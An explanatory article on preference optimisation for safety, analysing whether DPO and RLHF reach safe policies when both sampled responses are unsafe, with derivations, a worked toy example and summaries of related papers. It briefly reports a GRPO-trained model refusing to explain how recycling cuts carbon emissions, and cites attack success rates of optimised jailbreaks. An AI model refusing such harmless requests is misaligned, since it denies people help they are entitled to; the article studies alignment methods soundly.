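# Can preference optimisation reach an ideal aligned policy when every candidate response is unsafe?

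## What does preference optimisation aim at, and what is an ideal aligned policy?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons between responses. A person, or another model standing in for one, marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the language model towards the kind of response that is preferred. Developers usually apply it once a model can already follow instructions, and they like it partly because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to train a separate reward model, then train the language model to score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the reward model and trains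 the language model on the comparisons themselves.

Developers also use these methods to make models safer. But when a poorly aligned model is asked how to do something dangerous, two sampled responses may both be harmful, and one will still be marked as preferred. Whether training on such comparisons can produce a model that behaves well depends on the training target, which combines the starting model with people's preferences.

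### From pairs to rewards

Preference optimisation treats a language model as a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. DPO starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a model that has already learned from good demonstrations. In Rafailov and colleagues' method, the developer samples two responses to each prompt from this reference policy, and an annotator picks one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual terms for the two, calling the one picked the chosen response and the other the rejected response. The dataset is a list of triples (prompt, chosen, rejected). It contains no scores and does not record whether the chosen response was good.

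Getting numbers out of such choices takes an assumption, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

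Suppose, for example, that a dangerous prompt has only four possible responses. Response A gives detailed, harmful instructions, and B is a milder, vaguer version of the same harm. C is a bare refusal. D is safe and helpful because it declines the dangerous part and offers something useful instead. Let their rewards be 0, 1, 3 and 4, respectively. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer B to A about 73% of the time, and D to C equally often because the reward gap is also 1. They prefer D to A about 98% of the time.

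If the rewards were 100, 101, 103 and 104, all of these percentages would stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues point out that comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. This is harmless for their purposes because the constant does not affect the best policy either. But it means that no reward level separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, so a reward of 1 could belong to an excellent answer or a terrible one.

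### The objective and its solution

RLHF looks for the policy that earns high reward without straying far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

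Rafailov and colleagues give two practical reasons for penalising movement away from the reference policy. A learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and the penalty keeps the model's output varied. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, add a more basic reason. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They interpret the penalised objective as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

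The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does it with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which enforces the rule that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0,$$

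so $\log \pi(y)$ equals $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Exponentiating and normalising yields

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is the regularised optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an identity that shows why there is only one: the objective's value at any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta\,[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)]$. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same thing as closing the distance to $\pi^*$.

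DPO follows from turning the formula around. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real model. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference of two rewards for the same prompt, and there $\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of policies alone. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

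$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $h_\theta(y)$ is the log of the ratio of the trained policy's probability for $y$ to the reference policy's. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the policy class is flexible enough, and there are unlimited labels on every pair of responses, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is the regularised optimum, which is also the target of RLHF.

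### How safe is the regularised optimum?

Suppose the reference policy in the example is badly aligned and answers the dangerous prompt with A 60% of the time, B 38%, C 1.5% and D 0.5%. Its safe mass, the total probability it gives to safe responses, is 2%.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Regularised optimum, β = 1 | Regularised optimum, β = 0.25 | Safe optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
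| A, detailed harm | 0 | 0.60 | 0.272 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| B, milder harm | 1 | 0.38 | 0.468 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| C, bare refusal | 3 | 0.015 | 0.136 | 0.052 | 0.52 |
| D, safe and helpful | 4 | 0.005 | 0.124 | 0.947 | 0.48 |
| Unsafe share | | 98% | 74% | 0.05% | 0% |

At $\beta = 1$ the regularised optimum still puts about 74% of its probability on unsafe responses, even though the reward ranks the four responses correctly, the solver is exact, and the total probability of safe responses has risen thirteenfold. The starting model gave C and D so little probability that a reward advantage of two to four points could not make up for it.

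In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out when the regularised optimum favours the worse of two responses. The optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of the better response over the worse one by $\exp(\Delta r / \beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. If the reference policy favours the worse response by a larger factor than that, the optimum favours it too. In the example, A starts out 120 times as likely as D. The reward gap of 4 multiplies D's odds by about 55 at $\beta = 1$, so the optimum still gives A more than twice the probability of D, although annotators would pick D 98 times in 100. Yang and colleagues usefully describe DPO as pursuing a relative advantage over the reference policy rather than absolute alignment. They also argue that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever the optimum favours the worse response,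 which seems too strong. The substitution behind the DPO loss is an identity that holds whichever response the optimum favours, so with enough labels both methods head for the same policy.

The obvious remedy is a smaller $\beta$. At 0.25, the unsafe share drops to about 0.05%. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in one of their experiments, and at 0.1 the unsafe share in the example would be less than one in a hundred billion. The 74% therefore depends on one combination of rewards, reference policy and penalty. It shows what can happen when the reward is fully known, but not how often it happens.

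Turning $\beta$ down has its own difficulties, though. One is that the right value depends on where the model starts. Dymetman studies rewards that are either 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), which fits a plain safe-or-unsafe verdict well. If a share $s$ of the starting model's responses is valid and the developer wants a share $\mu$, the required penalty strength satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \log \frac{\mu}{1 - \mu} + \log \frac{1 - s}{s}.$$

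Reaching 90% valid responses requires a $\beta$ of 0.45 if the model starts at 50%, 0.23 if it starts at 10%, and about 0.16 if it starts at 2%, as in the example. With the same reward and $\beta$ left at 1, the valid share would rise from 2% to only 5%. A training run normally uses one $\beta$ for all prompts, although the valid share surely varies a great deal between them. Invalid responses also keep some probability at every $\beta$ above zero, because the exponential factor never reaches zero.

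The other difficulty is losing the variety that the penalty was meant to preserve. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The model picks each token by looking only at the one before it, so it cannot represent the exact optimum. At $\beta = 0.1$ it puts 97% of its probability on a single sequence, though nine are valid. Dymetman calls the general claim a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Losing variety may not matter much for a dangerous prompt, where one good answer is enough, but the same $\beta$ also applies to harmless prompts.

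That suggests treating the two kinds of prompt differently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, add an explicit KL anchor to the starting model on benign prompts only, so that it does not hold back safety updates on harmful ones. When they removed this anchor from their full method on an 8-billion-parameter model, the model refused 6.6% of harmless requests, up from 1.2%. This is decent evidence that the anchor helps on benign prompts, but the comparison does not measure the benefit of omitting it on harmful ones.

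### Safety as a rule

So far, only a lower reward has separated A and B from C and D. Many safety datasets also include a separate safety label for each response. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each response has a hidden cost $c(x, y)$ and is unsafe when that cost is above zero. The training algorithm receives only the resulting yes-or-no label. The pairwise choice then expresses helpfulness, and the label provides separate information about safety.

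It matters to keep helpfulness and safety separate because they can conflict. The most helpful reply to a dangerous request, in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, is often the most harmful one. Kim and colleagues trained one model with ordinary DPO on helpfulness preferences alone, and it answered safely on only 14.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a public test set. The rewards in the A-B-C-D example already rank the safe responses highest. If the rewards measured only helpfulness, A might well come first, and a smaller $\beta$ would then make the regularised optimum worse.

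Safety labels let us maximise the same penalised reward under a hard constraint that the policy gives zero probability to every response with a cost above zero. The solution, the safe optimum, comes from the same formula with the reward of each unsafe response set to minus infinity. Unsafe responses then have zero probability, and safe ones have probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(r(x, y)/\beta)$. A lot of earlier work used a softer constraint, which limits the average cost over the policy's responses. A policy can satisfy this constraint and still occasionally give A, because the average cost can be acceptable even when some responses are harmful.

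In the example at $\beta = 1$, the safe optimum gives C a probability of about 0.52 and D about 0.48. It produces no unsafe responses, but the bare refusal is slightly more likely than the better answer because the reference policy was three times as likely to produce it. At $\beta = 0.25$, the split is about 0.05 to 0.95. If the two safe responses had equal rewards, the split would be 0.75 to 0.25, which is the reference policy with its unsafe output removed. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and proves that it is the closest fully valid policy to the reference policy. Korbak and colleagues described the same kind of target in 2022 for a dialogue system that must never curse. The rule therefore prevents unsafe output, but the reference policy still influences which safe response is given.

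One can also move gradually between the two optima by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe response, as *BSO* does (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). A penalty of zero gives the regularised optimum, and the solution approaches the safe optimum as the penalty grows without limit. In the example at $\beta = 1$, a penalty of 2 leaves 28% of the probability on unsafe responses, 5 leaves about 2%, and 10 leaves roughly one part in eight thousand.

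How large a penalty is enough? Kim and colleagues prove that the unsafe share stays below $\epsilon$ whenever the penalty is at least

$$(r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log \frac{1 - \delta}{\delta} + \beta \log \frac{1 - \epsilon}{\epsilon},$$

where $\delta$ is a lower bound on the reference policy's safe mass. For an unsafe share of 1% in the example, this comes to about 12.5. The bound is cautious, since 5.7 would already do. The term with $\delta$ is the interesting one. It grows as safe responses become rarer, though only logarithmically, and at $\delta = 0$ the whole construction fails, because there is no safe probability left to share out.

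Kim and colleagues consider a positive $\delta$ a mild assumption, on the grounds that a refusal is always available. This is reasonable mathematically. An ordinary language model gives every string of text a nonzero probability, so its safe mass is never exactly zero. (For the same reason, such a model can get close to the safe optimum but never reach it exactly.) But a safe mass of one in a million also satisfies the assumption, and a few responses sampled from a model with so little safe mass are unlikely to include a refusal.

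### What people would endorse

People who speak of an aligned model usually mean one that behaves as people would want on reflection. Unlike both of these optima, this standard is defined without reference to the model that training started from.

Suppose the four rewards and $\beta = 1$ stay the same, but the starting model is better and answers with A and B 5% of the time each and with C and D 45% each. The regularised optimum is now about 0.6% unsafe, against 74% before. People would judge both a detailed recipe for harm and D the same way in the two cases, so the difference comes entirely from the starting model. A proof that some method recovers "the optimal policy" may therefore be correct and still establish little about whether anyone would approve of the result.

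The endorsed behaviour is also the hardest of these ideals to define. In the example it is presumably D nearly always, with some room for C, but no formula specifies it. Korbak and colleagues stress that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that choices about annotators, guidelines and pay shape it. In two well-known RLHF projects, annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. Many such projects hired people only from the United States, or from there and Southeast Asia. Given this much disagreement, Korbak and colleagues doubt that there is a single ground truth for the reward to match. That doubt seems to matter more for borderline requests than for the grossly dangerous prompts considered here, where most people would at least rank D above A.

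The ideals can coincide. If the rewards are right and $\beta$ is very small, the regularised optimum and the safe optimum in the example both approach a policy that always responds with D, which is roughly what people would endorse. But these calculations took the four rewards as given, and a developer has to learn them, including those of C and D, from comparisons. Two independent samples from the reference policy in the example would both be unsafe 96% of the time. Real models can be in a similar position. When Chen and colleagues sampled responses to harmful prompts in groups of eight during training, half of the groups contained no safe response. An annotator who sees A and B will pick B about 73% of the time, and from many such choices a developer can infer that B's reward is higher by 1. The remaining question is what happens if A and B are the only responses anyone ever compares.

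## Must one of the sampled responses come from the optimal policy?

If annotators only ever compare A with B, no pair contains a response that a good model should give. This sounds fatal if we think of the chosen response as a sample of ideal behaviour, and people often explain preference optimisation in roughly that way. But there are at least four different assumptions here, and they vary a lot in strength:

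- The chosen response is a draw from the target policy, the policy that training should reach. (For DPO this is the regularised optimum.)
- The target policy gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one.
- Both candidates are draws from the reference policy.
- Across the whole dataset, the candidates include the responses that the target policy would give. This is coverage.

With unlimited labels and a flexible enough policy, DPO needs only coverage. The other assumptions matter for other methods or for particular interpretations of DPO.

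### What the DPO derivation uses

Take one pair of responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let a large number of annotators judge it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share $p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ of them choose $y_1$. Let $z = \beta\,[h_\theta(y_1) - h_\theta(y_2)]$, which is the reward gap that the trained policy implies. The average DPO loss on this pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(z) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-z).$$

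The loss has derivative $\sigma(z) - p$, so it is lowest at $z = r_1 - r_2$. The regularised optimum satisfies this equation for every pair, so it minimises the total loss however often each pair occurs. It is the only minimiser as long as the compared pairs connect all the responses. The argument does not depend on where $y_1$ and $y_2$ came from or which one the optimum favours.

In the running example, suppose the developer samples pairs from the reference policy and annotators choose between them. The chosen and rejected responses then have these distributions:

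| Response | Reference policy | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Regularised optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, detailed harm | 60% | 48.4% | 71.6% | 27.2% |
| B, milder harm | 38% | 47.9% | 28.1% | 46.8% |
| C, bare refusal | 1.5% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 13.6% |
| D, safe and helpful | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.04% | 12.4% |
| Unsafe share | 98% | 96% | 99.7% | 74% |

The chosen responses are 96% unsafe, so they look much more like the reference policy than like the optimum. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them, would produce a model that is 96% unsafe. DPO doesn't need the chosen responses to come from the target policy, as imitation does, because it learns from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. D appears about 27 times as often among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, while A appears only two-thirds as often.

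The chosen responses can even come straight from the reference policy, with no selection at all. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives the distribution of rejected responses that makes DPO reach a given target $\pi^*$ in that case:

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

For the example at $\beta = 1$, the rejected responses would have to be 81% A, 19% B and about 0.1% safe. Roughly 98% of the pairs would then contain two unsafe responses. DPO would still move towards the regularised optimum, but it would learn about C and D only from the remaining 2%.

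### Does it matter which model wrote the candidates?

Rafailov and colleagues sample both candidates from the reference policy, but the proof above doesn't require this. The minimiser would be the same if the developer drew each candidate with equal probability from A, B, C and D, even though a quarter of the pairs would then consist of two unsafe responses, compared with 96% under the reference policy.

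The way responses are sampled does affect how quickly training finds the optimal policy. About six pairs in a thousand compare A with D under the reference policy, versus 125 in a thousand under equal sampling. In real training, the model also has to generalise to responses it hasn't seen, so the source of the candidates matters in practice. This is presumably why Rafailov and colleagues recommend that developers who use somebody else's comparisons first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, which brings the reference policy closer to the data. However, if the chosen responses to dangerous prompts are harmful, this step also trains the reference policy to produce harmful responses.

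The proof also assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but no real network can represent every distribution. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the link between DPO and RLHF becomes ambiguous once anything limits the policy, so DPO's practical success can't simply be credited to that link. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) proves that the two methods keep the same optimal solutions under restricted policy classes when DPO searches exactly the policies that RLHF's permitted reward functions generate. An arbitrary network or a run that stops early doesn't guarantee this match.

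Coverage is the assumption that can't be dropped. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observed that the pairwise loss leaves the optimal policy undefined when the comparisons impose too few constraints.

### When the chosen responses stand for aligned behaviour

Some theory describes the chosen responses as a sample of aligned behaviour. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat alignment methods as ways of measuring the divergence between an aligned distribution $\mathcal{D}^+$, which supplies the chosen responses, and an unaligned distribution $\mathcal{D}^-$, which supplies the rejected ones.

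The mathematics rests on a standard fact about f-divergences, a family of distance-like measures that includes the KL divergence. For any function $T$ that assigns scores to responses,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}[T(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}[f^*(T(y))] \le D_f(\mathcal{D}^+ \,\|\, \mathcal{D}^-),$$

where $f^*$ is a function that depends on the divergence. The best possible score function turns the inequality into an equality. An alignment loss computes the score from $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, so training the policy amounts to searching for the best score function, and the lowest loss reveals the divergence. In Haldar and colleagues' scheme, a method called KTO estimates the total variation distance and one called BCO estimates the Jensen-Shannon divergence. DPO corresponds to a divergence of its own. They also introduce a new method, KLDO, based on the KL divergence.

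None of this makes the policy converge to $\mathcal{D}^+$. For a single prompt, KLDO's minimiser is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{p^+(y)}{p^-(y)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of $y$ among the chosen and the rejected responses. (DPO has the same minimiser if the developer draws the chosen and rejected responses independently of each other.) With the columns in the table above and $\beta = 1$, this policy is 78% unsafe. That is close to the regularised optimum's 74% and a long way from the 96% of the chosen responses themselves.

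The formula also shows that good chosen responses aren't enough to recover the target policy. If the chosen responses come from the target policy and the rejected ones come from the reference policy, training returns the target at $\beta = 1$ and overshoots it at any smaller $\beta$.

So the theorems hold for any two sets of responses, and "aligned" is just the name of the chosen set. The divergence measures how much the two sets differ, whether or not the chosen responses are safe. The total variation distance between the sets is 1, the maximum, if annotators always choose C or D over A, and also if they always choose B over A. For the ordinary sampled pairs in the table, it is only 0.23.

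Whether the label fits therefore depends on the data, and Haldar and colleagues compared two sorts. In compliance-refusal data, the chosen response to a harmful prompt is a refusal and the rejected one complies, and for harmless prompts it is the other way round. In ordinary preference data, the chosen response is just the one that the annotator liked better. Papernotes' summary of the paper, on a website of such summaries, gives these results:

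| Model | Data | Separation of safe and harmful prompts | Overall robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Compliance-refusal | 9.19 | 92.04 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary preference | 3.34 | 60.76 |
| Llama 3.2 | Compliance-refusal | 5.75 | 95.02 |
| Llama 3.2 | Ordinary preference | 4.53 | 31.10 |

Separation here is the Bhattacharyya distance between the model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts. It tracks behaviour fairly well, correlating at −0.82 with attack success on SALAD, a collection of harmful prompts. The robustness score is harder to interpret, but it is probably relative to the other methods, because DPO scored only 5.59 on the Qwen model in the same experiments even though one of the attacks on it succeeded 4.62% of the time.

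The advantage of compliance-refusal data looks large on both models, but its cause is unclear. Every harmful-prompt pair in this data includes a safe response, and the safe response is always the chosen one. The improvement could come from the chosen responses resembling the target, or simply from having safe responses to compare. An experiment that added safe candidates and let ordinary annotators choose would help separate the two explanations.

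A later experiment shows that safe chosen responses don't guarantee a safe model. In *f-GRPO and Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same compliance-refusal data with a range of losses. After DPO, 37% of optimised attacks on a set of harmful requests called AdvBench still succeeded, as did 79% of those on SALAD. A loss based on a different divergence, Pearson's χ², reduced these rates to 0% and 16% with much the same general ability.

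They also tried GRPO, which ignores the chosen responses and trains on the model's own samples, scored by a learned reward model. This did worse than DPO on AdvBench (62%) and better on SALAD (67%), and a smaller model trained this way refused to explain how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint. The best overall score came from a loss that weighted the fixed pairs and the model's own samples equally, with attack success of 0% and 5%. Reliable chosen responses seem valuable in practice, even though DPO's derivation doesn't depend on them.

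### Treating behaviour as if the optimal policy had produced it

A related assumption causes more obvious trouble in robotics, where annotators often compare short segments of behaviour and a segment's value depends on what the robot does next. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which scores each action as if the optimal policy would take over afterwards. This amounts to treating every segment as if the optimal policy had produced it.

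Cho and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states. A robot following a poor policy does better from the second state, where it earns 10, while one following the optimal policy does better from the first, where it earns 20. If the data don't record which policy produced which segment, the learner receives contradictory preferences and attributes them to randomness in the environment. They call this likelihood mismatch.

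Their correction is to label every segment with the policy that produced it and to score it by its negative regret:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) - V^{\pi^*}(s) = \alpha \left[\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \bar{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*; s, a)\right].$$

$V^{\pi^*}(s)$ is the optimal policy's expected return from state $s$. $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the robot's expected return if it takes action $a$ and then follows its actual policy $\pi$. $\alpha$ sets how much the objective rewards varied behaviour. CPL uses only the first term on the right. The second term adds up how far the actual policy departs from the optimal one over later states, so a good action is no longer penalised for the poor actions that followed it.

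Cho and colleagues tested this on six simulated manipulation tasks, using data from policies that succeed 20% and 50% of the time. When each segment appeared in only one comparison, their method succeeded 66% of the time on average, against 40% for CPL. The gain was largest on picking objects from a bin, at 84% against 18%. A reward-based method called P-IQL averaged 58% but did better than theirs on three of the six tasks.

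When the source of a segment is unknown, one can assume that a deterministic policy chose the recorded actions. This assumption reduced performance slightly on data from similar policies and considerably on mixed data, where the labels are most useful.

The problem largely disappears for complete responses from a language model, because how harmful a response is doesn't depend on which model wrote it. The annotator sees the whole response, so there are no later states and the correction term is zero.

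Partial responses are different because an opening such as "These two chemicals react violently" could lead to a safety warning from one model and a recipe from another. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, extend the regret approach to this case. They argue that people judge an unfinished chain of reasoning by how they expect it to continue, and that the preference can reverse if people expect the reasoning to go badly. A developer who collects preferences on partial responses should therefore record which model would have finished them.

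### Must the target rank the chosen response higher?

A weaker assumption is that the target policy, even if it did not produce the chosen response, should give it more probability than the rejected one. Some approaches, such as *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, come close to this by treating preference data as information about the target language model. In the simplest model of this kind, the odds of choosing one response over another equal the ratio of their probabilities under the target. The target is then proportional to $e^{r}$ and does not depend on a reference policy. Making this assumption therefore means choosing a different target from the regularised optimum. In the running example, the new target would be about 5% unsafe, compared with 74% for the regularised optimum at $\beta = 1$.

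Yang and colleagues claim that DPO makes the same assumption without saying so. In logarithms, the condition that every pair must meet is

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l) + \frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta} > 0.$$

At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy's log-ratio for D against A is −4.79 + 4 = −0.79, so the condition fails. It would hold for any $\beta$ below about 0.84.

They call the policies that improve on the reference policy's log-ratio but still favour the rejected response the "undesirable solution space". Here that space contains every policy whose log-ratio for D against A lies between −4.79 and 0, including the regularised optimum. That optimum may well be undesirable, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy in this region can be exactly optimal under the RLHF objective.

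Their proof that DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent when the condition fails nudges the regularised optimum towards the chosen response and shows that the DPO loss falls. This works if every comparison of D with A has the same label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, though, about 2% of annotators choose A, and their labels belong in the loss too. The two cases come apart at $\beta = 1$:

| Policy | Log-ratio of D to A | Loss with Bradley-Terry labels | Loss if D always wins |
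|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −4.79 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Regularised optimum | −0.79 | 0.090 | 0.018 |
| D and A equally likely | 0 | 0.094 | 0.008 |
| D ten times as likely as A | 2.30 | 0.128 | 0.001 |

With Bradley-Terry labels, the loss is lowest at the regularised optimum, even though the condition fails there. If D always wins, the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, so DPO never converges to that optimum.

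But the same thing happens when the condition holds. For B against A, the optimum's log-ratio is −0.46 + 1 = 0.54, which is positive. If B is always labelled as preferred, DPO pushes this ratio towards infinity too. So the difference Yang and colleagues found between the two objectives is real, but the fixed label causes it, not the failure of their condition. They concede in their appendix that DPO's substitution is valid whether or not the condition holds.

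Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that, for separate pairs with one fixed label each, the DPO loss approaches its minimum when the policy gives no probability to any rejected response and some positive probability, however small, to each chosen one. Bradley-Terry labels rule this out because any response can win some of its comparisons. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, with such labels, a minimiser keeps every compared response that the reference policy could produce, including harmful ones such as A.

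Real datasets probably fall in between. Most pairs get a single label, but a model that generalises across similar pairs will be trained on conflicting labels and can't fit them all. The longer a flexible model trains on the same pairs, the closer it should come to the fixed-label case.

Yang and colleagues found that the condition failed in 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. The reward gap divided by $\beta$ averaged only 0.20, while the reference log-ratio had a standard deviation of 46.69. At the implied average reward gap of 0.02, annotators would choose the better response just 50.5% of the time. That seems too low, so the reward scores are probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. A more plausible gap of 2 would give 20 when divided by $\beta$, which is still less than half the log-ratio's standard deviation, so failures would remain common.

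It is less clear that these failures are bad. A log-ratio compares two exact strings of text, and longer responses usually have lower probability regardless of quality. Suppose a policy spreads 95% of its probability evenly over a thousand wordings of D and gives a single harmful reply 1%. Each wording of D is then about ten times less likely than the harmful reply, although the policy is safe at least 95% of the time. Safety depends on the total probability of all safe responses, which we can't measure by comparing a single pair.

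Yang and colleagues make a stronger point when they argue that DPO's gradient fades as it corrects a bad reference policy. At $\beta = 1$, the weight on the pair of D and A falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.008 when the two are equally likely. At $\beta = 0.1$ it falls only to 0.38. But log-ratios in real data are much larger in magnitude, and for a pair with a log-ratio of −46.69 the weight would drop to about 0.009 even at the smaller $\beta$. Weights this small could plausibly leave many pairs short of an even ratio.

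Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for giving the chosen response more probability than the rejected one. In the DPO loss this becomes a margin that the policy has to clear:

$$\gamma \left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

At $\beta = 1$, a $\gamma$ of just over 0.004 would be enough to make D more likely than A. Responses of several hundred words have such small probabilities that the formula as written would give far too large margins, so the working version presumably rescales them.

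CPO's gains on ordinary chat tests are modest. It won 26.6% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1% for DPO, and 32.6% against 28.9% on Arena-Hard. In a more interesting test, Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged Llama-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran each method on the rest. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is good evidence that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor, regardless of one's view of the equivalence theorem.

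These tests measured the general quality of the answers, not their safety. The constraint enforces whichever choice is recorded in the data, so if the annotator picked B over A, CPO guarantees that the policy will give B more probability than A.

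## Where do the candidates come from, and how often are both unsafe?

Pairs like A and B are a normal result of how people collect preference data. Developers use preference optimisation because they don't have an ideal policy, so they usually sample the candidates from the model they are trying to improve or one like it.

A very safe model would also be a poor source of candidates. If a model gives a safe response with probability $s$, two independent samples contain one safe and one unsafe response with probability $2s(1-s)$. This is 50% at $s = 0.5$ but about 2% at $s = 0.99$. Nearly every pair then has two safe responses, so the comparisons contain little information about harm.

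Many researchers reuse public datasets instead of collecting new comparisons. The responses in these datasets often come from older or weaker models than the one they are training. For example, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B, a much newer model, on HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic published in 2022.

### Two widely used datasets

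PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is one of the main public datasets for safety training. Its responses come from base versions of Meta's Llama models that Ji and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers. These models could follow instructions but had no dedicated safety training. Ji and colleagues avoided ready-made chat models so that other researchers would know exactly what data had gone into the fine-tuning. They also kept the models small, at 7 or 8 billion parameters, so that a research group could train them on a single machine with eight GPUs.

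The prompts are harmful by design. Language models wrote 77.6% of them, under instructions to produce questions that nobody would want a language model to answer, at three levels of severity. For each comparison, Ji and colleagues sampled one response and then ten more. After removing garbled text, they picked the second candidate at random from the three least similar to the first. The two candidates therefore differ more than two independent samples would, which should, if anything, produce more pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

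Annotators, with suggestions from GPT-4, then labelled each response separately. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 19 harm categories, such as violence, cybercrime and copyright. The annotators also compared the two responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The guidelines require them to pick the less harmful response even when both have the same severity level, unless the two are nearly identical.

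In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks how to break into a government database. Both responses recommend deceptive emails, and both have the labels "unsafe" and "severe harm". The annotators still marked one as more helpful and the other as safer. "Safer" only compares the two responses, so the one marked safer can still be unsafe.

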